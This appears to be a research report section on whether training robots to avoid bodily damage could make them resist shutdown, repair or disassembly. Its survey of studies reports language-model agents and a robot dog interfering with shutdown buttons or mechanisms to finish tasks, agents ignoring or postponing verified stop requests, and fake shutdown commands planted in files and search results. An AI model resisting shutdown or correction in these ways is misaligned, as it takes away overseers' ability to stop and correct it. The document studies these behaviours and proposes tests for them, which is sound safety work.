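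In this model, the spread follows a bell-shaped curve. A shape one standard deviation from the dangerous one receives 61 per cent of its effect, and a shape two standard deviations away receives 14 per cent. In the laboratory, the curve was much wider for harmful experiences than for harmless ones, with average widths of 0.752 and 0.028. If a robot learned in the same way, one bad fall could make it avoid many kinds of handling, while a calm repair would teach it little about the next one.

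The model can also produce *peak shift*, an effect observed in several species. After learning that one stimulus is harmful and a similar one is safe, the learner responds most strongly to a stimulus that differs from the safe one even more than the harmful one does. For example, a robot that had learned that a tilt of 10 degrees was safe and a tilt of 30 degrees meant a fall might react most strongly to 35 degrees, even if that tilt had never occurred in training.

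Avoidance can also sustain itself. A person who always presses the escape button never finds out that the similar shape is harmless. A robot that keeps learning after deployment could have the same problem if it always pulled away before a technician could finish working on it.

The results from human volunteers show that avoidance can spread to things a learner can distinguish from the real hazard, but they can't be used to predict how far it would spread in a robot. The volunteers knew from the instructions that some shapes were dangerous, whereas a network starts without that knowledge. The shapes differed in one respect, while a service visit differs from a fall in dozens of sensor readings. Many robots also stop learning before deployment, so neither good nor bad experiences with technicians would change their behaviour.

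### When protecting the body becomes the goal

Owners usually penalize damage because they want the robot to do its job for years at a reasonable cost, and keeping it undamaged helps. But the penalty makes the reward depend directly on the hardware being undamaged, as if that were valuable for its own sake.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends can have serious effects. Its central example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where it earns nothing. Occasionally it can move from there to a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point per step, and then to a goal state, where it earns a large reward and returns to the start. It can also stay in the preparatory state indefinitely.

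Suppose a robot delivers heavy parts. While it waits for a job, there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that one arrives. The robot then braces its joints to protect them from the load, which loses 1 point, and makes the delivery, which earns 100. A robot that always goes on to deliver earns an average of about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give bracing a reward of 5 points. Delivering would then earn about 1.03 points per step, but bracing forever would earn 5 per step. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore to keep bracing and never deliver, which loses 1 point per step under the original reward.

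The paper proves that in its example, any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends leads to this worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The theorem covers only those three states, but something similar has happened in a video game where an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The reward it had learned from people's judgements gave credit for getting close, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

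An agent can also treat a means as an end even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and agents earned points only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. If protecting its body was useful in every training task, a robot might similarly keep doing so when a technician needs to open it. That would be a reason to expect the function rule even though it is harder to learn than the sensor rule.

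### Whether policies pursue reward

Alex Turner, whose theorem on shutdown Thorstad criticizes, has questioned whether trained agents pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognize rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Training doesn't automatically make the agent want reward and see rubbish as a way to get it. The argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to how well its actions turned out. The Go1 was trained with a method of this type.

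A counterargument is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim for reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in training is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The CoinRun agent went right because of the same ambiguity.

If Turner is correct, the reward a robot would gain or lose in a shutdown it has never experienced is a poor guide to what it will do. The incentive explanation then works mainly for endings the robot could postpone in training. Each time postponing one led to more reward, training would have strengthened that behaviour, whether or not the robot cared about reward. The similarity explanation fits Turner's account more easily. He gives the example of someone who already runs away from wolves, is frightened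 by a bear, and learns to run away from large furry animals in general.

However, Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking, and he accepts that agents could come to value reward to some extent. A policy-gradient method can in principle produce a network that makes its own plans, and such a network might plan to get reward. A small walking controller like the Go1's has little capacity for that kind of planning, but a larger model controlling a whole household robot might have more.

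### When accepting shutdown carries over

If a network can extend learned avoidance to new situations, it might also extend learned acceptance of shutdown. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) investigated when an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a slightly different one.

The first result applies to agents that come close to the best possible total for a known reward. Suppose every policy within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then, with one exception, every policy within half that margin will shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps in a sufficiently similar setting, meaning one where the states lead to nearly the same rewards and later states.

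The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. A robot's standby mode could be such a state if the robot sits down and relaxes its motors but can still get up when a technician approaches.

Gunter and colleagues' second result doesn't require a known reward. It applies to a fixed policy whose output changes only gradually with its input, and it limits how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the setting changes. They had language models in mind, but a robot's trained network could meet similar conditions. If the robot accepts a slow lift at 10 degrees of tilt, it will probably behave much the same at 11.

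Neither result is very reassuring about a robot's first service visit. The guarantees are for small changes, and a technician's grip, a missing joint reading and a new foot can change many inputs at once. The first result also assumes that the agent pursues the reward its designers analysed, so it doesn't cover a robot that has learned one of the four rules instead. Gunter and colleagues count an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, so a robot that resisted a technician for a while first could still pass their test.

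### The closest experiments so far

As of December 2026, no known experiment combines damage training with shutdown, repair or disassembly. Existing studies cover one or the other. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) studies resistance to shutdown, among other behaviours, but in language models.

The closest experiment on shutdown in trained agents is a 2026 study by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, which Thorstad describes. Their agents move around a small grid and can press buttons that postpone the end of the game. The training is meant to make them neutral about how long the game lasts, so that they choose at random among the available lengths instead of always prolonging it. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. Thorstad mentions no damage penalties, so we can't tell from this experiment whether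 damage training would make agents press the buttons more often.

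## Evidence from robots and agents run by language models

The Go1's walking controller learned entirely from rewards in a simulation. A *language model*, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict large amounts of human writing. That writing includes many accounts of injury, death and people switching off machines, so the model may link these before anyone connects it to a robot or gives it a damage penalty.

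Several groups have tested whether agents run by language models let people shut them down, in one case with a real robot. The results are only indirect evidence for this question, because nobody had trained these systems to avoid bodily damage and none of the studies tested repair or disassembly. "Shutdown resistance" in these studies means any interference with a shutdown, whatever the cause.

### What a language model adds to a robot

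*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how robotics companies combine two kinds of network. The *orchestrator*, a language model, plans, talks to people and chooses the next action. The *executor* turns that choice into joint angles and grip positions. Orchestrators were still fairly small in October 2025; the humanoid maker Figure used one with 7 billion parameters.

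Training to avoid damage could affect either network. An executor trained like the Go1's controller might brace when a technician tips the robot. An orchestrator could recognize the technician from across the room, read the label on a switch and act before anyone touches the robot.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. The characters are based on real people and fictional characters, among others. If this is right, a language model in charge of a robot might respond to an off switch partly as a person, or a robot in a story, would respond to a threat of death.

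If the explanation by similarity is right, a shutdown by radio shouldn't trigger avoidance that the Go1 learned from falls, because the sensor readings differ. For a language model, however, shutdown and injury can also be similar in meaning. A damage penalty might then make the model resist a remote shutdown even though nothing touches the robot, and such resistance would no longer be clear evidence of an incentive to avoid shutdown. The model might also resist a silent software update if someone told it about the update. No known study has tested either possibility.

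Switching off a robot differs from death in some ways, because the file that holds its language model remains intact and other copies of the model may be running elsewhere. Developers can try to teach a model about such differences. *Conversations with Claude* quotes Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, in which the company says it wants Claude to explore what continuity means for an entity like itself, rather than assume that its experience mirrors a human's.

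### Low batteries and poisoned ground

Sharrock and colleagues observed by accident how a language model responded to a low battery, while preparing to test such models on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that made deliveries in an office. While Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in control, the battery fell to 19 per cent and the charging dock malfunctioned. The model was repeatedly told to dock again, and its replies grew into pages of mock error messages, therapy notes and song lyrics. The replies included a line from HAL 9000, the computer that refuses an astronaut's order in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

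The borrowed line fits the idea that the model was drawing on stories about machines that go wrong. But the robot's task was to dock, and nobody was trying to switch it off, so this was not shutdown resistance. The team couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models, and Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

The incident led them to try using a low battery to pressure models. They let the battery run down, made the model believe that the charger was broken, and asked it to share confidential information in exchange for a repair. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, possibly because it didn't understand that the document on the screen was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but revealed where the laptop was. Neither example includes a comparison with a full battery, so they don't show whether the threat of losing power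 made any difference.

When the charger works, the behaviour can be ordinary. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot that had to scan three places while its simulated battery ran low. In repeated trials, it interrupted the mission, returned to its shelter and recharged. It sometimes responded late because it finished its current movement first. An owner would want this self-maintenance, and it doesn't prevent anyone from switching the robot off.

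*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) comes closer to studying bodily damage, although its agents existed only in a simulation. They had to reach a treasure, and in some trials the route crossed lethal poison. When it did, task compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper presents its results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but turning back may just be a sensible reading of the task, since an agent that dies on the way doesn't reach the treasure either. Telling the agents they were players in a simulation game also changed their survival behaviour markedly, though by different amounts in different models.

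These were ordinary commercial models, so their caution probably came from what they had already learned. A robot run by such a model may therefore avoid some hazards before it receives any penalty for damage.

### Palisade's robot dog

The study closest to the case of the technician and the off switch is Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, from February 2026. The researchers put a language model in control of a robot dog and told the model to patrol a room. The model had access to the robot's camera and could issue movement commands. The room had a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would shut the robot down at its next action if pressed.

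When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 trials in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. The difference between the physical robot and the simulation may be due to chance, since a true rate of 52 per cent would produce three or fewer cases in ten trials about one time in seven.

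Nobody had to grip or tip the robot to press the button, so physical similarity to damage is a poor explanation for the result. The model may have been trying to finish its patrol before being shut down, or it may have linked shutdown with death. Pressing the button after the patrol would help distinguish these explanations, because the model would have no task left to finish. Researchers have made that comparison in software.

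### Finishing the task or staying alive

Palisade tested language models in software before it tested a robot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to.

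The rates varied widely between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the text a developer supplies before the conversation starts, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues had not expected this difference.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* responds to Palisade's first reports of these software tests. DeepMind's researchers built a similar environment, in which a model works through maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next one will trigger a shutdown. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of this environment.

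| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No priority instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save the answers first. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

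In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping its progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions about which goal mattered more, and that a survival drive wasn't needed to explain it.

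Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that the wording that worked so well for them may not work everywhere. When they tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment, some resistance remained. The simulated robot dog's remaining resistance could therefore reflect the wording of its instructions, a preference for staying on, or both.

Google DeepMind's results are evidence against a strong survival drive, but they fit the incentive explanation rather well. A task in the instructions can give a language model a reason to keep running, much as a task reward does for a robot. That reason disappears if the task is finished or clearly ranks below shutdown. A commenter on the post objected that the standard argument about self-preservation predicts exactly this kind of interference with a shutdown to finish a task. On this view, the clearer instruction outweighed the model's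 reason to resist without removing it. One of the researchers replied that stopping a shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a tendency.

The narrower tendency alone could cause trouble for a robot's owner, because robots nearly always have a task. But it would be easier to fix, since the owner could wait until the robot finished the task or tell it that shutdown comes first.

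The warning about being wiped and replaced is a more direct test of the link with death. It made no difference, which is some evidence that the link is weak. But Google DeepMind added the warning to instructions that already produced 100 per cent compliance. A small effect would have been easier to see with the less clear instructions, where 16 per cent of runs failed without the warning.

Other well-known studies have similar problems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies that report self-preservation in language models. One of them tested 16 models in crisis scenarios. The review rates both as weak evidence in favour because their results don't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario. In the crisis scenarios, for example, the model could preserve its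 goal only by taking a harmful action.

### Checking who sent the request

A model may also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility by letting agents check. They cut short a recording of an agent at work and inserted a request to stop. The agent could then stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. An agent that asked for the check got the result and could respond again.

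The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Biyani and colleagues planned 63,000 evaluations, covering seven models, 50 tasks or conversations from each source, six versions of the request and ten points at which to insert it. An agent failed to comply if it postponed or refused the shutdown, or tried to continue its task.

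The table shows the percentage of responses that did not comply. The columns marked "no check" come from a smaller set of runs, in which the request arrived as plain text with no trusted operator and no signature.

| Model | SWE-bench | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
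| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

Most models complied far more often when they could check who sent the request. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the plain requests, but it complied with every request it could verify, or at least did not keep working despite it. Only DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench ignored requests more often with the check than without it.

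The check may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.6-Sol used it in only 6.9 per cent of its Terminal-Bench responses, yet its rate fell from 3.7 to 0.3 per cent. The instructions that came with the check also identified the trusted operator and reminded the agent that the request was signed, which may have been enough to lower the rate for some models.

A low rate in the table doesn't always mean the agent stopped. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek stopped in 71.5 per cent of its responses and failed to comply in 8.5 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent it did neither, for example because its reply was empty or malformed. A robot that responded to a shutdown command in this way would still be running.

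Complying with every shutdown request without the check is also dangerous. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and search results that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, while Qwen stopped for none and Fable 5 for one. A household robot that shut down whenever it saw the words "shut down now" on a piece of paper would not resist shutdown, but anyone could stop it with a written note.

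### Why the agents carried on

Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason (38.6 per cent) was that the request seemed suspicious. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check before rejecting the request. On SWE-chat, the most common reason (25.8 per cent) was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in 52.1 per cent of the non-compliant responses.

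Some agents carried on after a signature check had confirmed who sent the shutdown request. This was true of 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In one of these cases, Kimi postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. On SWE-bench, failures to comply rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of a recording to 1.2 per cent in the last tenth. Agents also claimed more often in the later parts that their work was nearly finished.

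These reasons are consistent with Google DeepMind's account, which attributes the resistance mainly to the unfinished task. But they provide little evidence for or against a survival drive, because none of the eight questions used to sort them was about one. An agent that mentioned its own survival would probably have been sorted under "other" unless it also gave another reason. Biyani and colleagues also point out that the stated reason may differ from the real cause.

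The design has two limitations that matter for robots. It measures only what an agent does after a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant. A robot could do something similar by staying out of a technician's reach. The agents' goals also came from their instructions, not from training. Biyani and colleagues expect that an agent with unwanted goals from training might resist more, and a damage penalty could give a robot such a goal.

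Agents may also behave differently if they recognize a test. Two other models rated how likely each recording was to be an evaluation, from 0 to 1. With the shutdown request included, the average was about 0.79 for SWE-chat, 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. The test was therefore less obvious in SWE-chat, which uses real conversations. Four of the seven models complied in every SWE-chat case that counted as a decision. A similar test might work for robots if the shutdown request came during an ordinary job.

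### Side effects of fine-tuning

The models in these shutdown tests had not been trained to avoid damage, so the tests don't show how such training might change them. Developers often adapt a language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* shows that fine-tuning on ordinary-looking examples can cause behaviours that seem unrelated to them. The study covers 6,575 such sets of examples and eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown.

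People are not good at predicting these effects. In the study, 25 machine-learning researchers looked at sets of examples and chose which of the eight behaviours each set would induce. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63 per cent of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50 per cent, because many sets induced several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. A frontier language model was right in 86 per cent.

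The language model succeeded partly because it often gave resistance to shutdown as its answer, and this was a common side effect. In this part of the study, 67 per cent of the sets induced it, even though the researchers had deliberately included eight sets for each of the eight targets. They suspect that fine-tuning made the models more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original models often refused or answered with a disclaimer. If so, part of the change is in how readily a model answers, not in how it would treat an off switch.

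The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. The models were small, and the tests covered single written replies. These results don't show that fine-tuning a robot's orchestrator to protect its arms would make it resist a technician, but they do mean that a developer can't rule this out just because the training examples don't mention shutdown.

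If many kinds of fine-tuning can change how a model answers questions about shutdown, a difference between a damage-trained orchestrator and the original model might have nothing to do with damage. For a fair comparison, the matched robot would need an orchestrator with the same amount of fine-tuning on similar robot tasks, but without the examples of damage.

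## What counts as resistance and how to measure it

A robot that jerks its leg out of a technician's hands and a robot that blocks the way to its off switch both interfere with service, but they need different remedies. A test therefore has to show both how much a robot interferes and why.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Their first condition is that the system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues were thinking of future systems that could disable their own shutdown code, but the first condition is useful for simple robots too, since even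 a reflex can hinder a technician.

To measure resistance, a technician can follow the same written procedure on the damage-trained robot and on the matched robot, and record the share of attempts that succeed, the time they take, and the force they need. If opening a leg takes 40 seconds on the matched robot and 55 on the damage-trained one, the resistance is 15 seconds. The success rate matters because if a robot escapes half the time and stands still the other half, the average time for successful attempts would look normal.

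By this measure, a robot can also resist by not helping. If the matched robot lifts its foot when a technician taps it and the damage-trained robot doesn't, the damage-trained robot takes longer to repair.

### Five kinds of interference

The measure above counts effects, whatever their cause. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem partly by what an agent tries to do. When shutdown is appropriate, the agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. A reflex can delay a technician even when the robot isn't trying to prevent anything. The table separates five cases that an observer could easily confuse.

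| Case | Example | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | The arm jerks out of a technician's grip | The same reading causes the same jerk, whether it comes from a hand or a falling box |
| Unfamiliar situation | The robot freezes and doesn't lift its foot | It also freezes in equally strange situations that have nothing to do with service |
| Moving away | The robot walks off when a technician approaches | It also walks away from people who have no means of servicing it |
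| Acting to prevent the event | The robot blocks the path to the switch | Its movement changes when a different movement is needed to prevent the event |
| Justified delay | The robot sits down before its power goes off | The delay ends once the robot is safe, and doesn't occur if it is already sitting |

Designers may want to allow a justified delay in shutting down, even if it counts as resistance. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system told to shut down while constructing a building. It may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, but parts of it may have to stay active for days if it first takes down everything it has started to build.

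An engineer can test whether safety justifies a robot's delay in shutting down by varying its posture and how much work it has left. Suppose the robot needs four seconds to sit down. If it also waits four seconds when it is already sitting, or waits longer when it has more deliveries left, safety doesn't explain the delay.

### Moving the technician or the switch

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats in mazes. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a plus-shaped maze in which a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm. The rat may have learned where the food is, or it may have learned to turn right. To find out, the experimenter starts it from the south arm. If the rat learned the place, it turns left and reaches the west arm again, but if it learned the turn, it goes right and enters the east arm.

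The same method works for a robot. Suppose a technician walks towards a red switch on the left wall and the robot steps left, into the technician's path. It may be blocking the technician from the switch, or it may step left whenever someone approaches. If the engineer moves the switch to the right wall, a robot that is blocking the technician should step right. If the engineer removes the switch and the robot still reacts, it is probably responding to the person.

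The robot could also be responding to the look of the switch. In an early version of the maze experiment, the only landmark was a reflective disc, which the experimenters moved to see whether the rats followed it. Rats that did were still relying on something they could see to find the food. To test the robot, the engineer can install two identical switches, only one of which works, and let the robot see which one it is. The engineer then swaps the connections and lets the robot see the result. If the robot acts to prevent shutdown, it should now guard the other switch. The robot needs some memory for this test.

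Most of these tests don't apply to the Go1 because its controller can't detect a switch. If it resists when a technician lifts it before a shutdown, it is responding to the lift.

A test result from one stage of a robot's training may not hold at later stages. Goodman reports that the amount of training, the visual surroundings and emotional arousal all affect whether rats in a maze learn to go to a place or to make a particular turn. An engineer therefore needs to test the policy that will run on the finished robot, in surroundings like those where people will service it.

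### Removing the benefit of staying on

*Outcome devaluation* tests whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. In an early experiment by Adams, which *Investigating habits* describes, animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and let the animals press the lever again without a reward. Moderately trained animals pressed less, so the value of the reward had been guiding them. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), extensively trained animals may keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

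Other researchers have adapted the method to avoidance. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* describes a task in which people learn to respond to warning signals with the left or right foot to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. The experimenter then disconnects the electrode on one wrist. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the experimenters told participants about the disconnection and then ran nine trials without shocks. A participant who acts purely to avoid shocks stops responding to the signal for the disconnected wrist, while one who acts from habit keeps responding.

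The experimenter can remove the benefit a robot gets from staying on. If a language model controls the robot, letting it finish its task may be enough to do this, as in Google DeepMind's software tests. A small controller is harder to test because its reward exists only in training. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a method for trained agents in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, but they haven't run the experiment. The experimenter sets the reward for the outcome to zero in a separate training phase, then tests the agent without feedback so that it learns nothing during the test. An identical copy that skipped this phase shows how the agent would otherwise have behaved.

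In the robot's version of this phase, walking would earn no points and no technician or switch would appear. If the robot then resists shutdown less than its copy does, it had probably been resisting partly because of the benefit of staying on. The engineer also has to check that the robot can still walk well, because forgetting how to walk would also stop it from running away.

If the robot resists as much as before, the result is harder to interpret, because the robot may be resisting an event that resembles damage or repeating a habit it first learned when staying on earned points. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* shows how persistent such a habit can be in rats. The rats pressed a lever to avoid a shock, and a signal indicated that they were safe. When the researchers used morphine to change the signal's value, the rats kept pressing at the same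 rate until they had pressed the lever and experienced the signal with its new value.

The Go1's design makes this kind of persistence likely. Its policy and value networks are separate, so the value network could learn that walking no longer brings reward while the policy keeps the robot walking as before. *Predictive representations* links habits to *model-free* learning, in which an agent has no explicit model of the consequences of its actions. The Go1 was trained this way. But engineers can't assume that every model-free policy acts from habit, because *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found one that had learned to plan. Long training doesn't guarantee a habit either. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people.

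### How much reward a robot gives up

A robot may avoid the off switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with its task, or it may give up much of its work to avoid it. An engineer can measure this difference by how much task reward the robot gives up to avoid shutdown, repair or disassembly.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. On the short route, a technician switches it off harmlessly after the delivery. On a longer route, it makes the same delivery but stays on and does one more small job worth 1 point. The engineer varies how many points the robot loses by taking the longer route, including any extra damage penalties along the way. These invented results show how often each robot takes it:

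| Points lost on the longer route | Damage-trained robot | Matched robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 5% |

The matched robot takes the longer route half the time at a loss of 1 point, exactly what the extra job is worth. The damage-trained robot does so at a loss of 3 points. Damage training has therefore raised this threshold by 2 points, a fifth of the value of a parcel.

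The incentive explanation can't easily account for those 2 points, because damage penalties give the robot no extra reason to avoid a harmless shutdown. A robot that maximized the designer's reward would give up at most 1 point. The robot might give up the other 2 because the technician resembles some hazard, or because it learned a goal that differs from the reward.

*Corrigibility* provides a theoretical basis for this test. Soares and colleagues prove that if an agent values shutdown too little, it will accept a loss to make shutdown less likely. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for carrying on and none for being shut down, and a technician presses the switch half the time. The robot's expected score is 5 points. If blocking the technician cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent but takes c points off the score for carrying on, the expected score becomes 0.9 × (10 − c). Blocking is therefore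 worthwhile if c is less than about 4.4. If shutdown were also worth 10 points, the robot would have no reason to give up points to block the technician.

How much a robot will give up to avoid shutdown also depends on how well blocking works. If blocking reduced the chance of a press only to 40 per cent, the robot would gain from it only if c were less than about 1.7. A robot that gives up little may therefore place little weight on avoiding shutdown, or it may have learned that blocking seldom works.

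If resistance is measured by how much reward a robot gives up to avoid shutdown, it can also be negative. Soares and colleagues show that if shutdown is worth too much to an agent, the agent will accept a loss to make it more likely. A robot that expects more penalties than rewards might do the same. A score of zero doesn't guarantee safety either. In another of their results, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown gives up nothing to make sure that new machinery it controls will obey a shutdown command. A delivery robot like this might score zero and still let its radio receiver fail.

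The test assumes that the robot can trade one amount of reward against another. An engineer can check this first by offering the robot two ordinary jobs with different rewards. Brown and Young, who measured the preferences of maze agents, also counted how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps. Trials in which the robot freezes and takes neither route need a separate count too, since freezing isn't a decision to give up reward.

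Cullen and colleagues use a measure that doesn't involve a price. Thorstad gives their formula for *neutrality*, which measures how evenly an agent divides its trials among the possible lengths of an episode:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

Here p(l) is the probability that the episode has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. An agent that chooses one length 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47 regardless of which length it favours, so the score doesn't show whether a robot avoids shutdown or seeks it. Even a robot with a perfect score prolongs half of its episodes, which might be too many for a technician who has asked it to stop.

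### Value estimates before a service event

Behavioural tests can fail for decades to separate two explanations. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of dogs that received shocks they couldn't control and later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The dogs may have learned that their actions made no difference, or passivity may be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress when they have control. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment until Amat and colleagues silenced a brain region in rats that were ending shocks by turning a wheel. The next day these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second explanation had predicted.

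Engineers can look inside a robot's network, where the simplest reading is the value estimate. They record it just before a service event and just before a neutral pause, in which the robot stands still in the same posture and then resumes work.

Suppose the damage-trained robot's estimate is 68 before a pause and 41 before a shutdown, while the matched robot's is 67 and 60. The estimates fall by 27 and 7 points, so damage training accounts for an extra fall of 20. That would suggest that the network has linked the events before a shutdown with lost reward or with penalties. The fall alone doesn't show whether the cause is an incentive or similarity. If the estimate falls at a radio warning, that would suggest an incentive, while a fall only when someone tips the robot would suggest similarity.

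Value estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Training corrects them only for situations that occur in training, so the estimate for a robot with one leg removed may mostly reflect how the network happens to extrapolate. An engineer can train several value networks from different random starting points and compare their estimates. If one falls by 27 points and another rises by 10, neither is much use. Agreement between the networks is more encouraging, but networks with the same training can make the same mistake. In simulation, the engineer can let the episode continue and compare the estimate with the reward the robot actually receives.

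Even an accurate estimate may not predict what the robot does, as the CoinRun experiments showed.

### Locating a goal inside a network

A *linear probe* is a classifier that detects a particular kind of information in a network by taking a weighted sum of its activations, or internal numbers. An engineer could train a probe to distinguish damaging falls from ordinary walking, then apply it unchanged while a technician carefully lifts the robot. If the probe classifies the lift as damage, the network may represent damage and servicing similarly.

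However, the probe might only have learned to detect fast joint movement, so the engineer should also test it on a harmless jump. It would also be useful to compare it with a second probe that receives the raw sensor readings. If that probe confuses lifts with falls as often as the first, the sensor readings for lifts and falls were already similar, and another sensor might help to separate them.

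Bush and colleagues used this kind of comparison on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted where the agent would later step and which way it would push each box. Probes that received only the picture of the board did much worse, so the network had computed plans that weren't obvious from the board.

But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes this point about probes in general and says that researchers need to change the internal activity and see what happens. The change should affect the intended behaviour without disrupting everything else, and it should have a different effect from a random change.

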